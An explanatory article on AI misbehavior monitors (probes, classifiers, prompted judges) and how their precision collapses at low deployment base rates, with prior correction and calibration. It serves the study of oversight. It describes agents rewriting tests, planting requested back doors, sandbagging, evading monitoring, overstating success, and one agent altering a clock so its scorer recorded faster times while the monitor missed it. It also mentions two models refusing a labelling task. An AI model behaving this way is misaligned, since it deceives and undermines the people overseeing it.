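# Misbehavior monitors trained at one base rate and deployed at another

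## What a misbehavior monitor is and why its training data are unlike its traffic

A misbehavior monitor is a classifier that reads what an AI system writes, does or computes and raises an alarm when the signs of misconduct are strong enough. Most of these systems are language models working as agents. They receive a task in plain language, then run commands, edit files and send messages, sometimes over hundreds of steps, leaving a transcript. Misconduct includes reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on its task, for example by rewriting the test meant to check its code, and scheming, in which an agent hides that it is pursuing a goal its developers never intended. Developers also use the same kind of monitor to catch users who want a model's help with a cyberattack, and a good deal of the published engineering comes from that work.

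Training a model not to misbehave would be better than monitoring it for misbehavior. But *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that training against scheming may remove the behavior or only teach the model to conceal it, and that developers cannot reliably tell which has happened. A monitor therefore adds a further layer of defense.

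Builders train and test most monitors on datasets in which about half the cases are misconduct, then run them on traffic in which very few are. The share of cases that are actually misconduct is called the base rate, or prevalence, and written π. Some of the figures that describe a monitor change when the base rate changes, and whoever deploys the monitor needs to know which ones.

### How a monitor turns a case into an alarm

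Monitors differ mainly in what they read. A probe reads the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes internally for every token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the simplest version. Take the activation vector xⱼ at each of the n tokens in a text, multiply it by a learned vector of weights w, and average the results:

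f = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

The monitor then adds a learned constant b to f and applies the logistic function σ to get a score between 0 and 1. It raises an alarm if the score σ(f + b) is greater than the threshold τ.

Averaging can miss a short harmful passage in a long text, because the passage barely moves the mean. Some of the probes that Kramár and colleagues designed for Gemini, Google's language model, use the highest-scoring token or stretch of tokens instead. The probe that Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* scores every token as it arrives, using a compressed memory of the earlier ones, and raises an alert at the first score above the threshold. Such probes are attractive because they add very little computation, since the model has already computed the activations.

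A trained text classifier takes the transcript itself as input. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) built one by fine-tuning a small open language model on labelled transcripts to answer each with a single token, YES for reward hacking or NO for clean. The score is the probability the model gives to YES, divided by its combined probability for YES and NO. A transcript that scores above 0.5 counts as a hack.

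The remaining common kind of monitor, a prompted judge, needs no training. Someone writes instructions for a general-purpose language model, attaches the transcript and asks for a verdict. Quan and colleagues asked for a probability of reward hacking from 0 to 100 and flagged everything that scored 50 or more. Storf and colleagues asked for a suspicion score from 1 to 10, having found that a scale worked much better than a yes or no when false alarms had to be rare. A judge is quick to set up but expensive to run. Kramár and colleagues estimate that running a judge comparable to the monitored model on all traffic could double the cost of serving that model.

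A monitor's score is only a position on that monitor's own scale until someone has checked it against outcomes, so a judge's 50 out of 100 can't safely be read as a 50% chance of misbehavior. Among the judges that Quan and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2.2% of the innocent cases, while GPT-5 Nano, given the same prompt and cut-off, flagged 35.3% because its scores were high overall.

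### The two-by-two table

With the threshold in place, every case lands in one of four cells. Suppose a builder tests a monitor on 1,000 transcripts, half of them misconduct and half innocent, and gets this:

| | Misconduct | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 450 caught | 25 false alarms | 475 |
| **No alarm** | 50 missed | 475 cleared | 525 |
| **Total** | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The usual measures are all ratios of these entries.

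- **Recall** is the share of real misconduct that the monitor flags: 450/500, or 90%. Each of the other 50 cases is a missed detection.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of innocent cases that it flags: 25/500, or 5%.
- **Precision** is the share of alarms that are real misconduct: 450/475, or about 95%.
- The **base rate** is 500/1,000, or 50%.

The 95% precision depends partly on the monitor and partly on how many innocent transcripts the builder chose to include in the test. Recall uses only the misconduct column and the false positive rate only the innocent one, so both would have stayed about the same if the builder had tested on 5,000 innocent transcripts of the same sort instead of 500. Precision uses the top row, which combines the two columns. With 5,000 innocent transcripts, the same monitor would have raised about 250 false alarms, and its precision would have dropped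 to 450/700, or 64%.

Some benchmark builders avoid the problem by leaving out precision, which is the right choice for paired data. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 1,505 cases of misbehavior with a benign response and reports only a miss rate (one minus recall) and a false alarm rate (the false positive rate).

### Why builders enrich their data

An alternative is to train on a labeled random sample of real traffic. At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 would contain one bad transcript on average, so filling the left-hand column of the table above would mean reading about half a million transcripts.

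Natural examples of misconduct are slow to collect, even when people are looking for them. For *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) wanted transcripts of agents cheating at machine-learning research. Their agents rarely cheated when the instructions forbade it, and the hacks that did occur were of only a few types, such as inventing results or reporting only the luckiest run. The researchers called it "impractical" to collect enough natural hacks across a broad range of types. They collected 41 transcripts with natural hacks and created 128 with artificial ones. To create these, a language model inserted cheating commands into an existing transcript and altered the later output to match. Two other models audited the result, and the researchers settled the disagreements.

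Their collection also shows how much the base rate depends on whether a monitor scores whole transcripts or single commands. All 169 transcripts contain a hack, so the base rate by transcript is 100%. But the median transcript has 264 commands and the median number of hacking commands is one. In the typical transcript, 0.6% of the commands are hacks.

Labelling is also expensive. For the subtlest cases in AutoMonitor-Bench, where a model exploits a loophole in its task, Yang and colleagues had two domain experts review each response independently and kept the label only if both agreed. Experts who labelled a random sample of traffic this way would be paid nearly all the time to confirm that nothing had happened. Alfano and colleagues instead used a language model that works through a fixed series of policy questions, with several calls for each passage. That scales better but still uses a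 lot of computation on innocent material.

A low base rate in the training data also limits what a classifier can learn. If 0.1% of the training cases are misconduct, a classifier that clears everything is right 99.9% of the time, and the few positives can cover only a few of the forms that misconduct takes. This doesn't quite imply that training data should be balanced, although it is often taken to. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, compared probes trained on balanced data with probes trained on the same positives plus every innocent example available. They used spam emails and dishonest answers as stand-ins for misconduct and measured the AUC, which is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random innocent one. With 1 to 10 positives, the additional innocent examples raised the AUC of the best probes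 by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were only 0.000 and 0.007.

So innocent examples do no harm on these tasks, and they help when positives are very scarce. But the tasks are easy, and when the spam probes were applied to text messages, the ones trained on lopsided data lost a little recall. Positives are in short supply, and Tyagi and Heimersheim found that having a language model write more of them helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Generating ten or twenty times the original number made the probes worse, apparently because they began to learn the style of the generated text.

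In the lopsided sets, they weighted the training of most of their probes so that the two classes counted equally. Alfano and colleagues did the same. Of their labelled training passages, 22% are harmful, but harmful and benign passages carry equal weight in the training objective. The base rate built into a monitor's scores can therefore differ from the proportion of harmful examples in its training data, and anyone who later wants to adjust those scores needs to know the weights as well.

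### What the datasets contain

Storf and colleagues developed their scheming monitors on 2,000 synthetic transcripts and tested them on 7,500 transcripts from agents working in sandboxed software environments. In each set, exactly half the transcripts are scheming and half are honest. To produce the scheming test transcripts, the researchers gave an agent an ordinary task, such as adding storage to a cloud system, and then a secret second one, such as planting an administrator's back door. They deleted the secret instruction from the transcript and ran an automatic check on whether the sabotage had succeeded. They discarded the transcript if it had not, which removed about 49% of the runs with a secret task. The honest test transcripts came from agents with no secret task.

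Arithmetic can correct for the even split, but the origin of the positives is a harder problem. Every scheming transcript in that test set records sabotage that someone requested and that succeeded. Current models rarely scheme spontaneously, so Storf and colleagues had little choice, and they acknowledge that real scheming may look different.

Reward-hacking data follow the same pattern. Quan and colleagues assembled eleven public datasets, and in ten of them, 46% to 52% of the examples are positives. Some were already balanced because their makers had paired each hack with a clean solution. Quan and colleagues balanced others themselves. For example, they took 286 hacked runs from MALT, a collection by the evaluation organization METR, and matched them with 286 clean ones. The exception, CheatBench, has 19% positives, still far above the rate an operator would hope to see in deployment.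 In six of the eleven datasets, all the examples come from prompting for the behavior. Three contain only unprompted behavior, and two contain both.

Alfano and colleagues' training set is closer to real use, because more than half of its 52,387 conversations come from deployment. Even so, 46% of all the conversations in the set (24,322) contain something harmful.

### Label shift

Statisticians have a name for the simplest way in which test data and traffic can differ. Write x for a case as the monitor receives it and y for the truth about it, with y = 1 for misconduct and y = 0 for innocence. Let p stand for probabilities in the builder's data and q for probabilities in the traffic. Label shift means that

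q(y) ≠ p(y), while q(x | y) = p(x | y).

Under label shift, misconduct becomes rarer or more common, but misconduct cases and innocent ones each look the same as before. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate this with a model that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays, trained in August on records in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. During an outbreak in January, far more of the X-rays show pneumonia, but the disease itself may look no different on them. They add that the assumption also suits classifiers trained on an artificial class mix, and mention image recognition, where training classes are often balanced even though real ones rarely are. Misbehavior monitors are also trained on an artificial class mix.

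The assumption has a useful consequence. Let ŷ = f(x) be the monitor's verdict, alarm or no alarm, with the monitor and its threshold fixed. The verdict depends on the truth only by way of x. If the distribution of x within each class stays the same, then the distribution of verdicts within each class must stay the same too:

q(ŷ | y) = p(ŷ | y).

Recall is the probability of an alarm given misconduct, p(ŷ = 1 | y = 1), and the false positive rate is the probability of an alarm given innocence, p(ŷ = 1 | y = 0). Under label shift, both carry over from the test set to the traffic. Precision is the probability of misconduct given an alarm, p(y = 1 | ŷ = 1). It need not carry over, because it conditions on the alarm rather than on the true label.

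Label shift differs from covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but any given input is as likely to be misconduct as before. Covariate shift can happen when customers start using a coding agent for databases instead of websites. Label shift also differs from a change in what counts as misconduct, as when a company forbids its agents to install outside software that it used to allow, so the same transcript gets a different label. Deployments can involve all three changes at once, and a monitor developed on sabotage produced on request may well meet misconduct that looks different, but label shift is the case that allows exact calculation.

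Suppose that label shift holds exactly for the monitor in the table. Its builder developed it on data that were half bad and half innocent, where it catches 90% of misconduct and flags 5% of innocent transcripts. These rates are realistic. The probe of Alfano and colleagues detected 93.1% of harmful passages at a setting that flagged 5.44% of innocent test conversations. The monitor's operator now runs it on a million transcripts a day, of which 0.1% are bad (a round number for illustration, not a measurement). That makes 1,000 bad transcripts and 999,000 innocent ones a day, or 999 innocent transcripts for every bad one, compared with one for every bad one in the test set.

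## Working out precision at the deployment base rate

On an average day, the monitor catches 900 of the 1,000 bad transcripts. It also flags 5% of the 999,000 innocent ones, or 49,950 false alarms. Of the 50,850 total alarms, 1.8% are real. With the same monitor at the same threshold, 95% of alarms were real on the builder's test set.

### The formula

The count works for any base rate. Write r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Misconduct makes up a share π of the traffic and the monitor flags a share r of it, so real alarms amount to π·r of all traffic. Innocent cases make up the remaining 1 − π, so false alarms amount to (1 − π)·f. Dividing the real alarms by all the alarms gives:

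precision = π·r / (π·r + (1 − π)·f)

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence, with the alarm as the evidence. If label shift holds, the operator can take r and f from the builder's test and has to supply only π.

| Base rate | Real alarms per million transcripts | False alarms per million transcripts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 25,000 | 94.7% |
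| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15.4% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

Once the base rate is below 1%, lowering it further hardly changes the number of false alarms, because almost all the traffic is already benign. Precision keeps falling because the number of true alarms keeps dropping.

The relationship is simpler in odds, meaning the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it isn't. Dividing precision by one minus precision cancels the long denominator:

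precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × r / f

The ratio r/f is the likelihood ratio. Here it is 0.90/0.05, or 18, so a bad transcript is 18 times as likely to set off the alarm as an innocent one. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds of misconduct by 18 in both the test set and the traffic, but the starting odds differ. On the test set, the odds rise from 1:1 to 18:1. In the traffic, they rise from 1:999 to 18:999, or about 1:55, which means the probability of misconduct goes from 0.1% to 1.8%. If a transcript in the traffic doesn't set off the alarm, its probability of being bad falls from 0.1% to about 0.01%.

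The odds form also lets a reader adjust a published precision to a new base rate without knowing recall or the false positive rate. The reader converts the precision to odds, divides by the odds of misconduct in the test set, and multiplies by the odds of misconduct in the new traffic.

### How low the false positive rate has to be

Suppose the operator wants at least half of the alarms to be real. Then the odds after an alarm must be at least 1, so π·r must be at least (1 − π)·f. Rearranging gives

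f ≤ r · π / (1 − π)

When misconduct is rare, 1 − π is almost 1, so the rule reduces to a false positive rate of at most about π times recall. In the running example, that limit is 0.09%, while the monitor's actual rate is 5%. To meet the limit, the builder would have to remove about 54 of every 55 false alarms without losing any recall.

Better recall would barely improve precision. A monitor that caught every bad transcript but still flagged 5% of the harmless ones would have a precision of 2.0% instead of 1.8%. At low base rates, precision is close to π·r/f. Recall (r) is already near its maximum, while the false positive rate (f) can in principle fall by a factor of a hundred or a thousand.

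The same approximation shows how errors in the inputs affect the precision estimate. If the true base rate is three times the operator's guess, the true precision is nearly three times the estimate. The false positive rate matters as much, and a small test set measures it imprecisely. The builder's 25 false alarms in 500 innocent transcripts are compatible with a true rate from about 3.4% to 7.3%, and so with a precision in deployment from 2.6% down to 1.2%.

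The base rate, recall and false positive rate must also use the same unit, whether that is a transcript, a command or a message, and these are easy to mix up. Suppose a million transcripts arrive in a day, each with 264 commands, as in Li and colleagues' median transcript, and 1,000 of them contain a single hack each. The base rate is then 0.1% per transcript but 1 in 264,000 per command. A monitor that scored each command separately, caught 90% of the hacks and wrongly flagged only 1 innocent command in 100,000 would still raise about 2,640 false alarms a day against 900 real ones. About three quarters of its alarms would be false, even though its false positive rate is 5,000 times lower than 5%.

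### The base-rate fallacy

Clinical psychologists had this problem with personality tests. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) analyzed a questionnaire designed to pick out army recruits who would adjust badly to service. It identified 55% of the poorly adjusted men and wrongly flagged 19% of the rest. Meehl and Rosen supposed that 5% of recruits would adjust badly. Out of 10,000 recruits, the questionnaire would then flag 275 of the 500 poorly adjusted men and 1,805 of the 9,500 others, so only 13% of the men it flagged would be poorly adjusted. They also showed that more than half the alarms are real only if π/(1 − π) exceeds f/r, where π is the base rate, f is the false positive rate and r is the true positive rate.

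Meehl and Rosen also set a stricter standard, that an efficient test should produce more correct decisions than relying on the base rate alone. Their questionnaire would be right about 80% of the recruits, whereas passing everyone would be right about 95%. The monitor in the running example also falls short, because it is right about 95.0% of transcripts, whereas clearing every transcript would be right about 99.9%. But counting correct decisions treats an unnecessary review and a missed act of sabotage as equally bad, and few operators would agree that they are. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a monitor, and one that fails this standard may still be worth running.

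Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, tested whether people take base rates into account when they estimate probabilities. Participants read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a file of 100 people, and estimated the chance that each person was an engineer. Some participants were told that the file held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the others were told the reverse. One sketch described a careful, conservative man who liked carpentry and mathematical puzzles. However strong the evidence in a sketch, the two groups' odds should differ by a factor of (70/30)², or about 5.4. If 50% is right for a file with 30 engineers, 84% is right for a file with 70. The actual averages were 50% for the file with 30 engineers and 55% for the file with 70. For a deliberately uninformative sketch, both groups gave a median of 50%. Participants who had no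 sketch used the base rate correctly.

Doctors have made a similar mistake with mammograms. *Probabilistic Reasoning in Clinical Medicine* (Eddy, 1982) describes a woman who had a 1% chance of breast cancer before her mammogram came back positive. The test detects about 79% of cancers and wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women, so the formula gives her a 7.7% chance of cancer. In an informal sample, Eddy reported, about 95 out of 100 physicians put it near 75%.

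A slightly earlier survey used almost exactly the numbers of the running example. For *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results*, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978) asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard how likely someone with a positive test result is to have a disease, if the disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test has a 5% false positive rate. Eleven of the 60 gave the correct answer, about 2%, and the most common answer was 95%. Those who answered 95% seem to have taken "5% of healthy people test positive" to mean "5% of positive results are wrong". Someone who sees a 5% false positive rate in a monitor's documentation can make the same mistake, and a balanced test set won't reveal it, because about 5% of the alarms there really are wrong.

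*The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1980) proposes that people neglect base rates because they rank information by how relevant it seems and let the most relevant item override the rest. In one problem from the study, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident. Of the city's cabs, 85% are blue and 15% are green, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says the cab was green. The probability that it was green is 41%, but people typically answered 80%, the witness's reliability. On Bar-Hillel's account, the testimony seems more relevant because it is about this cab, while the base rate is about cabs in general. When Bar-Hillel replaced the witness with evidence that was itself only a statistic about the two fleets, people were more willing to combine it with the base rate. A monitor's alarm resembles the witness's testimony more than the base rate, because it is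 about one particular transcript and often comes with a written explanation of what looks wrong there.

People are much more likely to solve these problems correctly when they see counts instead of percentages. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave 60 students 15 problems of this kind, some stated in percentages and some in "natural frequencies", which are counts of cases as a person might meet them. Stated this way, the mammogram problem describes 1,000 women, of whom 10 have cancer. Eight of the 10 test positive, and so do 95 of the 990 without cancer, so 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer. This doesn't require Bayes' theorem, because the counts already include the base rate. The students reasoned correctly in 16% of cases with standard percentages and 46% with natural frequencies. A later review by McDowell and Jacobs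 (2017), *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning*, found lower figures across the literature, roughly 4% and 24%. Most people still get the answer wrong with natural frequencies, but several times as many get it right. It is easy to report a monitor's expected performance as "900 real alarms and 49,950 false ones a day" instead of, or as well as, "90% recall at a 5% false positive rate".

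### Koehler's objection

Koehler (1996) reviewed this literature in *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered* and concluded that psychologists had oversold the fallacy, because the experiments didn't show that people ignore base rates. Even in the engineer problem, people's answers shifted a little in the right direction when the base rate changed. In other studies they shifted much further, especially when people had learned the base rate from experience or could think of it as a frequency. Koehler also objected to the standard used to judge answers correct, arguing that it is a mistake to apply Bayes' theorem without checking its assumptions and that real base rates are often ambiguous, unreliable and unstable.

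A reviewer who opens 50 alarms and finds one real case can see without a formula that most alarms are false. The risk of misjudging precision is greatest for people who have to decide before any alarms arrive, such as a manager choosing a monitor or an outside assessor reading a safety report. They have a benchmark result but no experience of the deployment traffic.

A more serious problem for anyone using the formula is that the base rate depends on which cases one counts. Suppose that a tenth of the million daily transcripts come from long, unsupervised coding jobs, and that these contain 900 of the 1,000 bad ones. The monitor would raise 5,765 alarms on the coding jobs, of which 14% would be real, and 45,085 on everything else, of which 0.2% would be real. Across all transcripts, 1.8% of alarms would be real. An operator who knows only the overall base rate will treat all the alarms alike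 and waste most of the review effort on transcripts from outside the coding jobs.

Neither part of Koehler's objection makes the 95% figure apply at deployment. Uncertainty about the base rate matters a great deal if the choice is between 30% and 70%, as in the engineer problem. But if the operator knows only that it lies between 0.03% and 0.3%, precision is between 0.5% and 5.1%, so nearly every alarm is false anywhere in that range. The objection is mostly about whether people reason badly, which doesn't affect the arithmetic.

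### Intrusion detection

Computer security researchers reached the same conclusion in the 1990s about systems that search a network's activity logs for signs of intrusion. Axelsson (1999) imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. That makes 20 records in a million evidence of an intrusion, a base rate of 0.002%. A detector that flags all 20, and wrongly flags 1 innocent record in 100,000, also raises 10 false alarms, so its precision is about 67%. With a more realistic recall of 70%, the precision is 58%.

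So losing almost a third of the recall lowers precision by 9 percentage points. A tenfold increase in the false positive rate, to 1 in 10,000, would lower the perfect detector's precision from 67% to 17%. Because of this asymmetry, the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concludes that the false alarm rate is "the limiting factor" for an intrusion detector. Axelsson thought the required rate, on the order of 1 in 100,000, might be unattainable in some cases.

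The exact requirement depends on Axelsson's assumptions, particularly the choice to count log records. At a base rate of 0.1% per transcript, a monitor of AI agents can have a false positive rate about 50 times higher. A monitor of individual commands, with one hack in 264,000, would need a lower rate than Axelsson's detector. Erbacher returned to the argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and concluded that researchers should analyze false positives as deeply as true ones. This is sensible advice for a monitor whose alarms are 98% false, because if a single harmless habit of the agents causes a third of the false alarms, fixing it will raise precision more than any possible gain in recall.

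### An AI benchmark that reports precision at a chosen base rate

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) is one of the few AI benchmarks that do this calculation for their readers. It tests whether a monitor can predict misconduct from an agent's early steps, before the agent does anything openly unethical. In one example, an agent handling university admissions publishes criteria, revises the weights in a rubric and discusses which applicants suit which faculty. Each step is defensible, but together they prepare the agent to choose candidates tied to particular professors. A language model wrote the benchmark's 1,000 trajectories, or sequences of steps, in pairs of one ethical and one unethical version.

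The researchers then asked how the monitors would perform if 8% of cases were bad. As an illustration, they described a detector that catches 90% of bad cases and clears 90% of good ones. At a base rate of 8%, only 44% of its alarms would be real. They called a monitor informative if it missed no more than 25% of unethical trajectories and had a precision of at least 70% at that base rate. None of the seven monitors in their main comparison met both criteria.

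The table gives their figures for four of the seven. The last column shows their precision recalculated for a base rate of 0.1%, using the odds method above.

| Monitor | Share of unethical cases missed | Precision at 8% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 13.9% | 34.9% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 31.8% | 44.5% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 26.8% | 89.2% | 8.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62.1% | 89.6% | 9.0% |

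At a base rate of 8%, the larger Qwen model looks nearly good enough. It only just exceeds the limit on misses, and about nine in ten of its alarms are real. At a base rate of 0.1%, fewer than one in ten of its alarms are real.

GPT-5.4 isn't in the table because its reported precision was 1.000, which means infinite odds and can't be converted to another base rate. A precision of 1.000 also doesn't show that the false positive rate is zero. An evaluator who sees no false alarms among 500 innocent cases can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.6%. GPT-5.4 reportedly missed 30.8% of cases. At that miss rate and a base rate of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.6% would mean a precision of about 10%.

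The choice of 8% is the weakest point in the exercise, as the researchers acknowledge. The figure comes from studies of how often users send malicious queries to chatbots, and the researchers used it only as the closest available proxy for how often models themselves misbehave. If agents misbehave less often than users do, the results at 8% are too favorable. On the other hand, predicting misconduct from innocent-looking first steps is harder than recognizing it in a finished transcript, so the miss rates are probably higher than an ordinary monitor's would be.

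### MALT and the rerun with newer models

METR built MALT to test its own monitors. Quan and colleagues took their 286 hacked runs from this collection, which has 10,919 agent transcripts from 21 models, mostly on software and research tasks. In 103 of them, a model cheated without being asked. Another 1,505 come from models that METR told to misbehave, chiefly by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). A second model then edited the recorded reasoning in these transcripts to remove mentions of the instruction. Reviewers confirmed 1,014 runs as benign. Another 8,229 are presumed benign, with an estimated labelling error of 6%.

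METR reported its monitoring results only on transcripts that people had reviewed, and the 6% error rate shows why. If all the errors were overlooked reward hacks and a monitor caught 87% of them, it would correctly flag about 5% of the supposedly benign runs, and the evaluator would count those flags as false positives. Even a monitor that never flagged a truly benign run would appear to have a false positive rate of about 5%, so nobody could use those runs to show that a monitor had reached 0.09%.

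The monitors were prompted judges that read a transcript in chunks and scored it from 0 to 10. METR set the false positive rate at 5% because its staff could check roughly that many false alarms during an evaluation. At that setting, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. Their AUCs were 0.96 and 0.91, but a high AUC doesn't guarantee useful precision at a low base rate. The monitors also missed some obvious cases. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, altered the clock so that its scorer would record a thousandth of the real time. The monitor, o4-mini, gave that run a score of 0 and praised its legitimate optimizations.

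These results show how misleading precision can be. With 103 reward hacks and 1,014 benign runs, the base rate is about 9%, and 87% recall at a 5% false positive rate gives a precision of 64%. With 1,505 prompted sandbagging runs and the same benign runs, the base rate is about 60%, and 78% recall at the same false positive rate gives a precision of 96%. The monitor for reward hacking has better recall but much worse precision, only because METR had fewer examples of reward hacking. At a common base rate of 0.1%, the order reverses and the difference nearly disappears: precision is 1.7% for reward hacking and 1.5% for sandbagging. METR warns that the frequency of labels in MALT is not a meaningful measure of how common the behaviors are.

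It adds that the prompted examples are often obvious and that real sandbagging may leave no trace in a transcript. Recall in deployment could therefore be lower than 78%. METR concludes that such monitors can be useful where people have time to check some false alarms, but that there is still "significant room for improvement" where only very few false alarms are acceptable.

A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated METR's tests with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two others, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to do the labelling. The prompt was kept close to METR's original so that the results would be comparable. At a 5% false positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking, which leaves little room to improve recall, at least on the kinds of reward hacking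 in MALT. They caught around 80% of the sandbagging, hardly more than METR's 78%.

Hall and Thompson were particularly interested in the false alarms that would result from auditing agents throughout the economy. A news report on the study, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, gives the result as 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. This is far better than the running example's 1.8%, almost entirely because the base rate is higher. With a 5% false positive rate and recall between 80% and 98%, a precision of 40% requires 3% to 4% of all transcripts to be bad. At a base rate of 0.1% and the same false positive rate, an auditor with 98% recall would raise about 102,000 false alarms for every 2,000 catches.

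Some measured rates are nearer to the higher figure. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2% of them and severe cases of misrepresenting success also in around 2%. At a base rate of 2%, the auditor with 98% recall would raise 2.5 false alarms for every catch, and the monitor of the running example would have a precision of 27%. An operator looking for overstated success in coding sessions may therefore find a 5% false positive rate tolerable. For deliberate sabotage, which is presumably much rarer, the same rate would produce too many false alarms to be useful unless something else filtered them.

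Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested don't seem feasible when it is very important to catch nearly every instance of bad behavior. But they consider them "extremely useful" for estimating how common bad behavior is on average. Someone who wants only the overall rate doesn't have to identify the 900 real alarms among the 50,850, and can try to subtract the expected number of false alarms from the total.

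## Correcting a monitor's probabilities for a known base rate

The 1.8% precision in the running example is an average over all the alarms. Most monitors also score each transcript, and a transcript that scores 0.999 deserves more suspicion than one that barely crosses the threshold. If the scores are accurate probabilities at the base rate of the builder's data, an operator who knows the base rate of the traffic can convert each score to the right probability for that traffic. This conversion is called prior correction.

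### The formula

Suppose the monitor gives transcript x a score s, and that s is the true probability of misconduct in the builder's data, where the base rate is π_old. By Bayes' theorem, the odds are the likelihood ratio of everything in the transcript times the odds of the base rate:

s / (1 − s) = [p(x | misconduct) / p(x | innocent)] × [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

Under label shift, the likelihood ratio is the same in the traffic, so only the last factor changes. The operator divides by the old prior odds and multiplies by the new ones:

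s′ / (1 − s′) = [s / (1 − s)] × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

The natural logarithm of the odds is called the logit. On that scale, prior correction just adds a constant:

logit(s′) = logit(s) + logit(π_new) − logit(π_old)

If the base rate is 50% in training and 0.1% in deployment, the correction divides the monitor's odds by 999, which is the same as subtracting 6.91 from the logit. A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, which become 19 to 999, or a probability of 1.9%. A score of 0.999 means odds of 999 to 1, which become 1 to 1, or 50%.

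| Score on balanced data | Corrected to a 1% base rate | Corrected to a 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.95 | 16% | 1.9% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 91% |

For a probe that computes σ(f + b), the operator only has to subtract 6.91 from b.

Researchers in several fields found this formula independently. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derived it for any number of classes and already called it "well-known". They trained a neural network on equal numbers of cases from two artificial classes and tested it where one class made up 10% of cases. Correcting for the true base rate raised the network's accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the two-class version as a theorem about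 true probabilities, so it holds for any classifier whose estimates are right at the old base rate.

Political scientists needed the correction to study wars. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) uses 303,814 records, each covering a pair of countries in one year. In 1,042 of them, the pair was at war. King and Zeng showed that a researcher can collect all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, fit a logistic regression, and then correct its constant term. If the sample had equal numbers of warring and peaceful pairs, the correction would be to subtract 5.67 from that term. King and Zeng traced the method to work in epidemiology and econometrics in the 1970s.

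The old base rate in the formula has to be the one that training built into the scores. If the builder weighted the classes, the old prior odds are the total weight of the misconduct cases divided by the total weight of the innocent ones. Alfano and colleagues gave the two classes equal total weight when they trained their probe, so its old base rate is 50%, although 22% of the training passages are harmful. Using 22% would convert a score of 0.95 to 6.3% rather than 1.9%.

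### Why the scores need calibrating first

Prior correction assumes that the scores are calibrated on the old data, so that about 95% of the cases scored at 0.95 there are misconduct. Suppose the old data is balanced and a monitor gives 0.999 to a group of test transcripts of which only 95% are misconduct. The error is only about five percentage points. After correction to a base rate of 0.1%, the monitor's score becomes 50%, but the true probability is 1.9%. The correction shifts every logit by the same amount, so any error in the logit remains, and close to 1 a small error in probability is a large error in the logit.

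Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, measured the error left after prior correction in a simulation where they knew every true probability. In their rarest setting, positives made up 0.22% of cases, and the simulated classifier gave the scores of a model trained on roughly balanced data. Prior correction was exact if those scores were exactly right for the balanced data. But when the classifier was overconfident, giving 95% when the true probability was 80%, the typical error after correction was 0.88 percentage points, four times the average probability.

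Calibration also matters if the operator estimates the new base rate from the monitor's scores. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the error in the estimate is proportional to the shift in the base rate and grows with the miscalibration.

A builder calibrates a monitor by holding some labelled cases out of training and using them to fit a function from raw scores to probabilities. This also removes the problem of training weights, because the old base rate is then the share of misconduct in the held-out cases.

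### Calibration methods

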